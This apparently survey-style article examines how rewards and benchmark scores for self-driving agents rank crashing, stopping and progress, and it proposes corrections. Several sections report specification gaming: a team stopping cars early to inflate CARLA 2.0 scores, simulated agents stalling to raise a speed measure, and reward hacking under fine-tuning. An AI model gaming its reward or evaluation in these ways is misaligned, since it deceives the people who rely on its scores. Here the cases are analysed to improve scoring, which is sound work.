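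The argument's weakness is its assumption that training finds the best policy. CaRL completed 82% of its routes on average and scored 64, so the trained agent was some way from optimal. When policies are imperfect, the way the reward ranks them matters. Suppose one policy completes 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, while another completes 70% and refuses the rest. Under CaRL's reward, the first averages 79.6 and the second 70, even though most people would rather share a road with the second because it never crashes.

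Even a perfect training algorithm wouldn't remove the problem, because the best choice between risky actions depends on how the reward values bad outcomes. Suppose the car is halfway along its route and can either cross a dangerous junction or stop for good. If the chance of a crash is p, crossing returns 50(1 − p) − p on average, before discounting, and stopping returns 0. Crossing is better unless p exceeds about 98%, so the best policy under this reward would cross even with a 95% chance of crashing. Designing the reward to have the same optimum as CARLA's driving score wouldn't prevent this, because that score has a similar flaw.

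Ranking only the best trip correctly seems good enough for training in a simulator where nearly every route has a safe solution, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a car should set off in thick fog or which of two flawed policies to put on the road. A designer who wants a reward that serves both purposes could start with T at 1 and raise it as the car improves, as Knox and colleagues propose for collision penalties in general. Jaeger and colleagues list T as a fixed value.

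### Ranking the objectives

Another approach is to stop combining safety and progress into one number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. No amount of progress can make up for a worse result on safety.

For each possible action, their agent separately estimates the range of likely returns on each objective. It uses a range rather than an average so it can distinguish an action that is always mediocre from one that is usually good and occasionally disastrous. To compare actions on safety, it takes the best value any action achieves at each point in the range and measures how far each action falls short. It discards actions that are clearly less safe than another. If two actions are about equally safe, it compares them on the next objective.

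The words "about equally" matter because under a strict ranking, a negligible gain in clearance would outweigh any amount of progress, and the car might never move. The team therefore sets a tolerance and treats smaller differences as ties. In the ten-block trip, a car with a small tolerance would wait at the light, however long it took, because running it carries a 2% risk of a crash. If the tolerance were wide enough to treat that 2% as a tie, the car could run the light to make progress. The designer no longer has to express the value of safety in units of progress, but does have to decide how much extra risk is negligible.

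The team tested this at CARLA junctions without traffic lights, using layouts the agent had not seen in training. The comparison agent used the same learning method with a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum: success, collisions | Ranked: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7%, 24.8% | 81.6%, 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3%, 47.2% | 67.9%, 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4%, 53.8% | 63.7%, 35.3% |

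The improvement seems to come from the ranking and the way the agent compares actions, not just from giving each objective its own estimate. An agent that kept separate estimates but averaged them to choose an action did worse than the weighted sum, with success rates between 37% and 59%. Tightening the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 helped further.

Unlike CaRL's reward, a ranking automatically puts a parked car above a crashed one. But it doesn't give the agent the skill to avoid crashes. In the densest traffic, the agent that put safety above everything else still collided on more than a third of its trips. The ranking also omits traffic signals. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that an external component could check whether the car obeys them and feed the result into the ranking.

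### Self-play with varied weights

Gigaflow, the self-play system that rarely ran red lights, does not use a single set of reward weights during training. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. The simulator generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks and, according to the paper, averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

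Gigaflow's reward is a weighted sum of many terms. The weights vary at random from car to car, and each car receives its own weights as an input, so one network learns to drive in many styles. At test time, the designers choose the weights. *TerraZero* (2026) uses the same method, and its designers can change how the car drives by adjusting the weights, without retraining the network.

Sisask and colleagues list the weights for their own version, in which a car can earn up to 2 in total for reaching its waypoints. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts twice the car's collision weight, which the simulator draws between 0 and 1. Ignoring the small per-step terms, crashing halfway at that speed scores higher than parking if the car's weight is below 0.5 and lower if it is above 0.5. A collision ends the trip only for cars with a weight of 0.5 or more.

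Half the cars therefore have a reason to drive even if they crash often, and the other half have a reason to be careful. Because all the cars share a network, the careful ones may benefit from what the reckless ones learn about steering and traffic. This could have the same effect as gradually raising the penalty, although none of these studies tested that directly. For their tests, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum, which selects the most careful driver.

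Jaeger and colleagues point out that learning many driving styles may take more data than learning one. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, Gigaflow scored 93.8 after about a trillion samples, while a version of CaRL scored 93.1 after a billion. Gigaflow's count includes a sample for every car in the scene, and its simulator is so much faster that the total computation was similar.

Results also vary between implementations. On one set of CARLA routes, the better of Sisask and colleagues' two models had a driving score of 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Their models had about a tenth as many parameters and had trained on a map of Tartu rather than on CARLA's towns. Much of the gap came from signal violations. The cars also left the planned route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Some got stuck when they pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, and neither vehicle moved again.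 Their Transformer model's record on collisions with other vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

### Additive rewards that still work

Several recent systems do well with rewards that add terms together. Even Jaeger and colleagues got their best nuPlan scores this way. The nuPlan metric is partly a weighted sum, so they added time to collision, comfort and speed to route completion in the same proportions as the metric. They also doubled the training data. With both changes, the scores rose from 91.3 to 93.9 with recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 with reactive traffic. They don't recommend this reward in general, because a similar one made CaRL perform worse in CARLA.

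*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a car that drives from camera images, using a reward that sums four terms. The car learns its path mostly by imitation and its speed by reinforcement learning. For each recorded scene, the program tries 32 target speeds, simulates two seconds of driving for each and compares the results. The penalties are 30 for hitting a vehicle, 50 for a pedestrian, 10 for a traffic cone, and 10 or 30 for crossing a solid line. Progress earns at most 1, given at the last step. The fourth term subtracts the distance between the car and where the recorded driver was at that moment.

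The team removed terms one at a time and tested each version on ten difficult routes.

| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Routes completed with a perfect score | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to recorded driver only | 53.58 | 20% | 0.83 |
| + collisions | 63.54 | 20% | 0.41 |
| + collisions, lane keeping | 67.26 | 40% | 0.21 |
| + collisions, lane keeping, progress | 74.00 | 40% | 0.09 |
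| Collisions, lane keeping and progress, without distance | 65.66 | 30% | 0.31 |

Every term seems to help, but with only ten routes, a single route changes the success rate by 10 points. The progress term has a surprisingly large effect, given that it can add at most about 0.14 with the paper's discount factor of 0.9. The training method may explain this, because it rescales the rewards within each group of 32 speeds. If none of the speeds leads to a crash or a line crossing, the large penalties don't apply, and small differences in progress and distance determine which speed the car learns to prefer.

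The distance term does most to keep this car moving. If the car drives 5 metres per second slower than the recorded driver for the full two seconds, it loses about 32 points, slightly more than for a single collision with a vehicle. This discourages pointless stopping, but it also penalizes caution that the recorded driver didn't show. Without the term, the car lacked behaviour that the other rules don't cover, such as obeying traffic signs. Gao and colleagues hope to replace the term with a reward learned from human preferences.

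*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, adds some reward terms and multiplies others. In its reinforcement-learning component, DriveRL, the agent loses 1 for a collision and at least 2 for leaving the road, and either ends the trip. It earns 0.5 once for reaching a goal. At every step it also earns 1/110 of the product of six scores between 0 and 1, for lane position, comfort, speed limits and similar qualities. Trips last 110 steps, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 from these scores.

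A car that stands still could also earn that 1, if all six scores stayed perfect. A complete trip earns 1.5, and a crash halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The reward is therefore highest for finishing, lower for parking and lowest for crashing, which is how most people would rank them. Before discounting, driving beats parking only if the car succeeds on more than 75% of trips, a far higher threshold than CaRL's. DriveRL still learned from scratch and made good progress in tests, though an untrained agent might be expected to freeze under this reward. It probably helped that the goals were close, since they came from where the recorded driver went over the following seconds.

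DriveRL scored 95.2 on nuPlan with recorded traffic and 94.3 with reactive traffic, higher than both CaRL and Gigaflow. A camera-based planner trained to copy it scored 95.3 on the related NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The reward is only one possible reason for these scores, because DriveRL also used a different network and traffic simulation and trained on 96 GPUs. Larger mini-batches improved its training, which is further evidence that training on a reward with several terms can benefit from scale.

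The main version of DriveRL has no penalty for running a red light. When the team added one in a separate experiment, violations in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the signal fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six reported nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations and so the improvement earned no points.

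## Benchmark scores as targets

Benchmark scores have the same kinds of gaps as hand-written rewards, and people can exploit these gaps when they tune a car to a test. For example, a team interested only in its nuPlan ranking would have dropped DriveRL's red-light penalty. A training algorithm can also exploit the gaps if the score is its reward, as it now is for many driving models.

### A driving score that paid for stopping

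CARLA's main public benchmark, the Leaderboard, sends each car along fixed routes with staged hazards. The driving score is route completion multiplied by an infraction factor. *SimLingo* (2025) explains that in version 2.0 this factor started at 1 and shrank with every infraction. *TransFuser* (2022) lists the main multipliers, which version 2.0 kept: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light.

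On the ten-block trip, this score gives sensible results. A car that waits at the light scores 100, and one that runs it without crashing scores 70, however long the light stays red. But on a long route, each infraction reduces the credit for all the road already covered. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a car that makes enough mistakes can therefore raise its score by stopping early.

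Suppose a route is L kilometres long, the car completes a fraction x of it, and its infractions multiply the score by I per kilometre on average. The expected score is then about

100 · x · I^(xL).

Driving slightly further increases x, which is a large relative gain near the start and a small one later. It also shrinks the infraction factor, by the same proportion for every extra metre. The score peaks where the two effects balance, at 1/x = −L ln I, or

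x = −1 / (L ln I).

For their own car, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 and used L = 10.295. The best plan was to stop after 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of the route. The best distance, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on the length of the route, so the same car should stop after 1.18 kilometres on any longer route. With L = 10.295, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. One vehicle collision about every five kilometres brings I down to that level.

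The car's driving model, TransFuser++, had learned by imitating a rule-based planner, and nothing in its training rewarded stopping, so the designers added the stop themselves. The car tracked its distance with its speed sensor and set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. The designers chose a distance slightly beyond the calculated optimum because I and L were only estimates. They then tested the model with and without the stop on 20 long validation routes.

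| Car | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns, drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld from training, drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld from training, stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The formula predicts about 4.1 for stopping after 1.5 kilometres, reasonably close to the measured 5.10. It predicts only about 0.2 for the car that completed 68.5% of its routes. The measured 0.96 may be higher because the benchmark averages over routes, so a few routes that happen to go well can raise the result.

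On the official test routes, the model scored 5.6 and came second to one that scored 6.9. None of the leading entries completed more than 18.1% of the distance, so Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. This is less certain for the other teams, since a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route. But the CARLA team confirms that participants had worked out the strategy of stopping early over time, and says it goes "against the spirit of the leaderboard".

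The incentive to stop depends on route length. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, has routes about 150 metres long with one hazard each. The same model scored 84.2 there, where stopping offered no scoring advantage.

An agent trained with the version 2.0 score as its return would have the same incentive as the designers, but this case doesn't show that it would find the strategy. CaRL's reward largely avoids the problem because a later violation removes at most one point of the progress already earned.

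### Two corrections to the score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by the infraction factor per kilometre instead of the factor for the whole drive. The expected score is then 100 · x · I, where x is the fraction of the route completed and I is the per-kilometre factor, so the score rises steadily until the car finishes.

CARLA chose a different correction for version 2.1, which it introduced in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infraction factor is now

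P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …),

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is its severity. The severity is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The announcement describes the new penalty as linear, but only the denominator grows linearly.

A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route shows the difference most clearly. That rate is realistic for current models. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) measured 1.21 vehicle collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++ on the training routes and 1.63 on the validation routes.

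| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Per-kilometre proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |

Under version 2.0, this car should stop after about two kilometres. Both corrections make finishing the best choice, but the per-kilometre proposal gives 60 points to a car that has hit ten vehicles. Zimmerlin and colleagues made the multipliers five times smaller in their own tests, so a vehicle collision multiplied the score by 0.12. With these multipliers, multiplying their published averages gives roughly 4.8 for the car that drove on and 2.1 for the one that stopped early.

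Their averages also show that infractions don't come at a constant rate. Under the stricter multipliers, the factor per kilometre was 0.07 for the car that drove on and 0.18 for the one that stopped, so the longer drive had more or worse infractions per kilometre. A likely reason, according to Koran and colleagues, is that a collision often leads to further infractions because the car fails to recover.

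Version 2.1 removes the gain from stopping only if infractions are spread fairly evenly. Suppose a car has completed 80% of its route without an infraction and sees a difficult junction ahead. It scores 80 if it stops for good, 100 if it finishes without an infraction, and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle but still finishes. Stopping gives a higher expected score if the chance of a collision is above about 49%. This is a standing-still threshold like those for collision penalties, and it seems reasonable, since most people would want a car to stop if it had an even chance of crashing.

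Version 2.1 also penalizes a car for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. It can apply this penalty only when the car completes each quarter of the route, so a car that stops for good never incurs it again. The leaderboard ends the route if the car takes no action for 180 seconds.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The NAVSIM benchmark scores short plans instead of whole trips. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds as eight positions, half a second apart. A simulated car then follows the plan while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. Because those vehicles don't react, the test can't measure how other drivers would respond to a plan that cuts in front of them.

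The first version of NAVSIM combines five results, each between 0 and 1, into the PDM score, or PDMS. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. EP measures progress relative to a rule-based planner, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. Papers usually report the score as a percentage.

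PDMS has no traffic-light term. If a plan crosses on red and hits nothing in the recording, it loses no points for the offence. The second version of NAVSIM adds a traffic-light term and a driving-direction term to the product. The extended score is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

TLC is 0 if the car violates a signal and 1 otherwise. DDC, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026), is 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres and 0 beyond that. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), LK penalizes driving too far from the lane centre for too long, except at junctions, where the centreline data may be unreliable, and EC penalizes abrupt changes between successive plans. HC replaces the old comfort term.

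EPDMS also excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This avoids penalizing a plan for an offence that may reflect a faulty map or an unusual scene, but it can excuse real offences too. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a recorded driver in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. A model that copied this driver could still pass the traffic-light check. The rule allows this, but none of the studies here reports a model exploiting it. NAVSIM's maintainers have corrected the filter that applies the rule, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction under separate names.

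A car that is already stationary could score well by staying put. If it loses only the progress term, it scores 7/12 (58%) under PDMS and 11/16 (69%) under EPDMS. If a moving plan scores 100% when it avoids every serious violation and 0 otherwise, moving has the higher expected score only when the chance of avoiding every serious violation is above 58% under PDMS or 69% under EPDMS. In published results, however, models trained on these scores have more often erred by moving too much than by staying still.

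### Outscoring the human driver

In Lian and colleagues' evaluation, the recorded human drivers have a PDMS of 94.7. They have perfect marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lose points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.4. A planner therefore has to drive further than they do in four seconds to beat their score.

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, trained a planner on paths that scored well on the benchmark. For each training scene, they tried thousands of smooth variations on the human driver's path, scored each with the benchmark's own rules, and kept those that scored at least 95 and passed further safety checks. In 55% of the scenes where any paths qualified, at least one outscored the human driver's.

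The largest version of the planner scores 95.6 on PDMS, about a point above the human drivers. Its progress score is 93.4, but it scores only 99.3 on avoiding collisions and 99.1 on staying on the road. PDMS therefore ranks a planner that sometimes crashes above drivers who never crashed in these scenes. This isn't strictly an exploit, because PDMS explicitly trades safety against progress across scenes, but few people would consider the planner the better driver.

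Its lead also depends on which version of the score is used. A smaller version of the planner beat a rival, WA-JEPA, by about 3 points on PDMS after training on about the same amount of data, but on EPDMS it scored 91.2 to WA-JEPA's 91.7. Rao and colleagues had trained it on the terms of PDMS, the older score, plus driving direction. It lost points mainly on lane keeping and on consistency between successive plans, which its training had not covered.

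More training data made the second problem worse. On NAVSIM's harder test, which includes artificially generated follow-up scenes, it raised the EPDMS from 50.8 to 56.1 but lowered the score for consistency between plans in those follow-up scenes from 70.6 to 32.3. Rao and colleagues also tested the largest planner in HUGSIM, a simulator in which each executed plan changes what the car sees next. The planner completed only 56% of the average route, although this was the best result in their comparison.

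### Using the score as the reward

Researchers often take a model trained by imitation and fine-tune it with reinforcement learning on one of these scores, as *DriveReward* does with PDMS. *CARE-Drive* (2026) gives an extra reward for progress only when the plan is safe. The best setting raised PDMS only from 88.7 to 88.8, and doubling the extra reward took the score slightly below its level without that reward.

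Fine-tuning can correct some human mistakes. Lian and colleagues looked at scenes where the human driver's EPDMS was below 80. Their method starts from the human's path and uses reinforcement learning to improve it. It raised traffic-light compliance from 70.4 to 77.5 and the overall score from 50.0 to 60.8, but consistency between plans fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

The clearest observed case of a model gaming a driving measure comes from a different task. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) trains simulated road users that researchers can steer towards a higher score for a chosen quality, such as speed or safety. Steering an early version towards a better speed score improved that score greatly, but most vehicles achieved this by stalling instead of driving at realistic speeds. The paper therefore also reports how many vehicles move less than 0.1 metres per step, how the vehicles'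 average speed compares with the recording, and how many leave the road. These checks revealed the problem without any change to the speed measure.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested EPDMS itself as the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate human driving, then fine-tuned it with GRPO, which samples several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

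On recorded test scenes, the progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.944, but collision avoidance fell from 0.953 to 0.897. EPDMS itself fell from 0.651 to 0.612. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path grew from 2.5 to 6.9 metres.

Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the product in the formula. A plan that clips the edge of the road gets zero, and so does one that leaves the road and hits a car, so the model can't learn which was worse. If every plan in a group gets zero, the model learns nothing from that scene. If every plan passes the safety checks, small differences in progress can determine which plans training reinforces, as in *PerlAD*. This would explain the shift towards faster plans, although part of the decline may come from the test scenes being harder than the training scenes.

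Here, training on the score lowered it, whereas in the usual exploit the score rises while the driving gets worse.

### Turning safety terms into limits

Girgis and colleagues' alternative, Constrained GRPO, removes the safety terms from the product and sets a limit on how often plans may violate each one. The main reward is the weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. Collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction may each occur in at most 1% of plans. The training objective is

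J_R − λ₁(J₁ − 0.01) − λ₂(J₂ − 0.01) − λ₃(J₃ − 0.01),

where J_R is the average main reward, each J is the rate of one violation, and each λ is the current weight on that violation. If the model breaks a limit too often, the program raises its weight. If the model stays within it, the weight falls. All the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1, so a serious safety problem automatically reduces the emphasis on progress. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations and doesn't have to guess the right penalty for each.

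GRPO makes the weights harder to control because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose the plans for a scene have a standard deviation of 0.1 in progress and 0.5 in road departures, and the two terms have equal weights. Adding the terms before dividing gives road departures five times as much influence on the update as progress. Constrained GRPO avoids this by dividing each term by its own standard deviation before applying the weights.

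The table compares the methods on NAVSIM. The results are for recorded scenes, except in the last column, which is for artificial scenes that test whether the car can correct its course.

| Training after imitation | Avoids collisions | Stays on road | Progress | EPDMS, recorded | EPDMS, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on EPDMS | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
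| GRPO on a sum with equal weights | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with the same limits | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constrained GRPO made less progress but stayed on the road far more often, which raised its EPDMS well above the imitation model's. The limits seem to account for most of the gain, since PPO with the same limits also did well and scored higher than Constrained GRPO on the artificial scenes. Adding the terms before dividing lowered Constrained GRPO's score on recorded scenes from 0.774 to 0.743.

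Neither method met its targets on the test scenes. Constrained GRPO's plans avoided collisions 95.7% of the time and stayed on the road 92.8% of the time, against a target of 99% for each. There was no separate target for obeying traffic lights, because the model almost always obeyed them in preliminary runs. The rule-based planner that NAVSIM uses to measure progress still scored higher overall, at 0.834 on recorded scenes, though it is given information that the models must infer from camera images.

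### Repairing a score based on human ratings

Some benchmarks score a plan by comparing it with paths that people have rated. On Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark, each scene has up to three rated paths, and a plan scores high if it is close to a highly rated path at both 3 and 5 seconds. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) identified two loopholes that a model might learn to exploit if this score were its reward.

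The score has two loopholes. It does not measure the plan between the two checkpoints, so the car could swerve at 4 seconds and return by 5. It also counts only the rated path that gives the highest result, so a model could learn to match whichever well-rated path is easiest to copy in the training scenes, without learning what the raters preferred. Lu and colleagues anticipated both loopholes and changed the reward in advance.

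They added checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and replaced the best match with a weighted blend of all the rated paths. At each checkpoint, the reward is the sum over rated paths of

weight × rating × closeness,

where the weight is proportional to e^(τ × rating). The constant τ controls how strongly the blend favours higher ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the model can't change them by moving towards a particular path.

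Suppose three paths are rated 9, 6 and 4, τ is 0.3, and closeness is 1 on a path and 0 far from it. The weights are about 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. Under the original rule, a plan that follows the path rated 9 scores 9, and one that follows the path rated 6 scores 6. Under the blend, they score about 5.5 and 1.5, so settling for the lower-rated path is much less attractive.

Lu and colleagues trained the model on 338 driving sequences and tested it on 100 others, using the original score for the test. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 7.696.

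| Reward used in training | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.990 |
| More checkpoints only | 7.965 |
| Blend only, τ = 1.0 | 8.147 |
| Blend and more checkpoints, τ = 1.0 | 8.130 |
| Blend and more checkpoints, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The blend seems to help, while the extra checkpoints made almost no difference. But the test score also leaves out the path between 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't have detected the swerving that the extra checkpoints were supposed to prevent. A better test would have compared the paths at 4 seconds for models trained with and without the extra checkpoints. The differences between the rewards are also small for 100 test sequences, particularly since the team picked each run's best saved model by its score on those same sequences.

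Lu and colleagues did observe something that looks like gaming in a separate comparison. Their main method samples 16 plans per scene, two for each of eight driving intents, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. When they instead sampled all 16 from the single intent the model predicted, its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its test score fell from a peak of 7.864. They call this a standard sign of reward hacking, but it could also be overfitting, in which a model memorizes what works in a small set of scenes without exploiting any flaw in the score.

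With three other ways of choosing a single intent, the test score also peaked early and then declined, never reaching 8. All these runs used the repaired reward, so closing the two loopholes wasn't enough to stop the decline. Sampling plans from all eight intents worked better, probably because the model could compare distinct manoeuvres instead of small variations on one.
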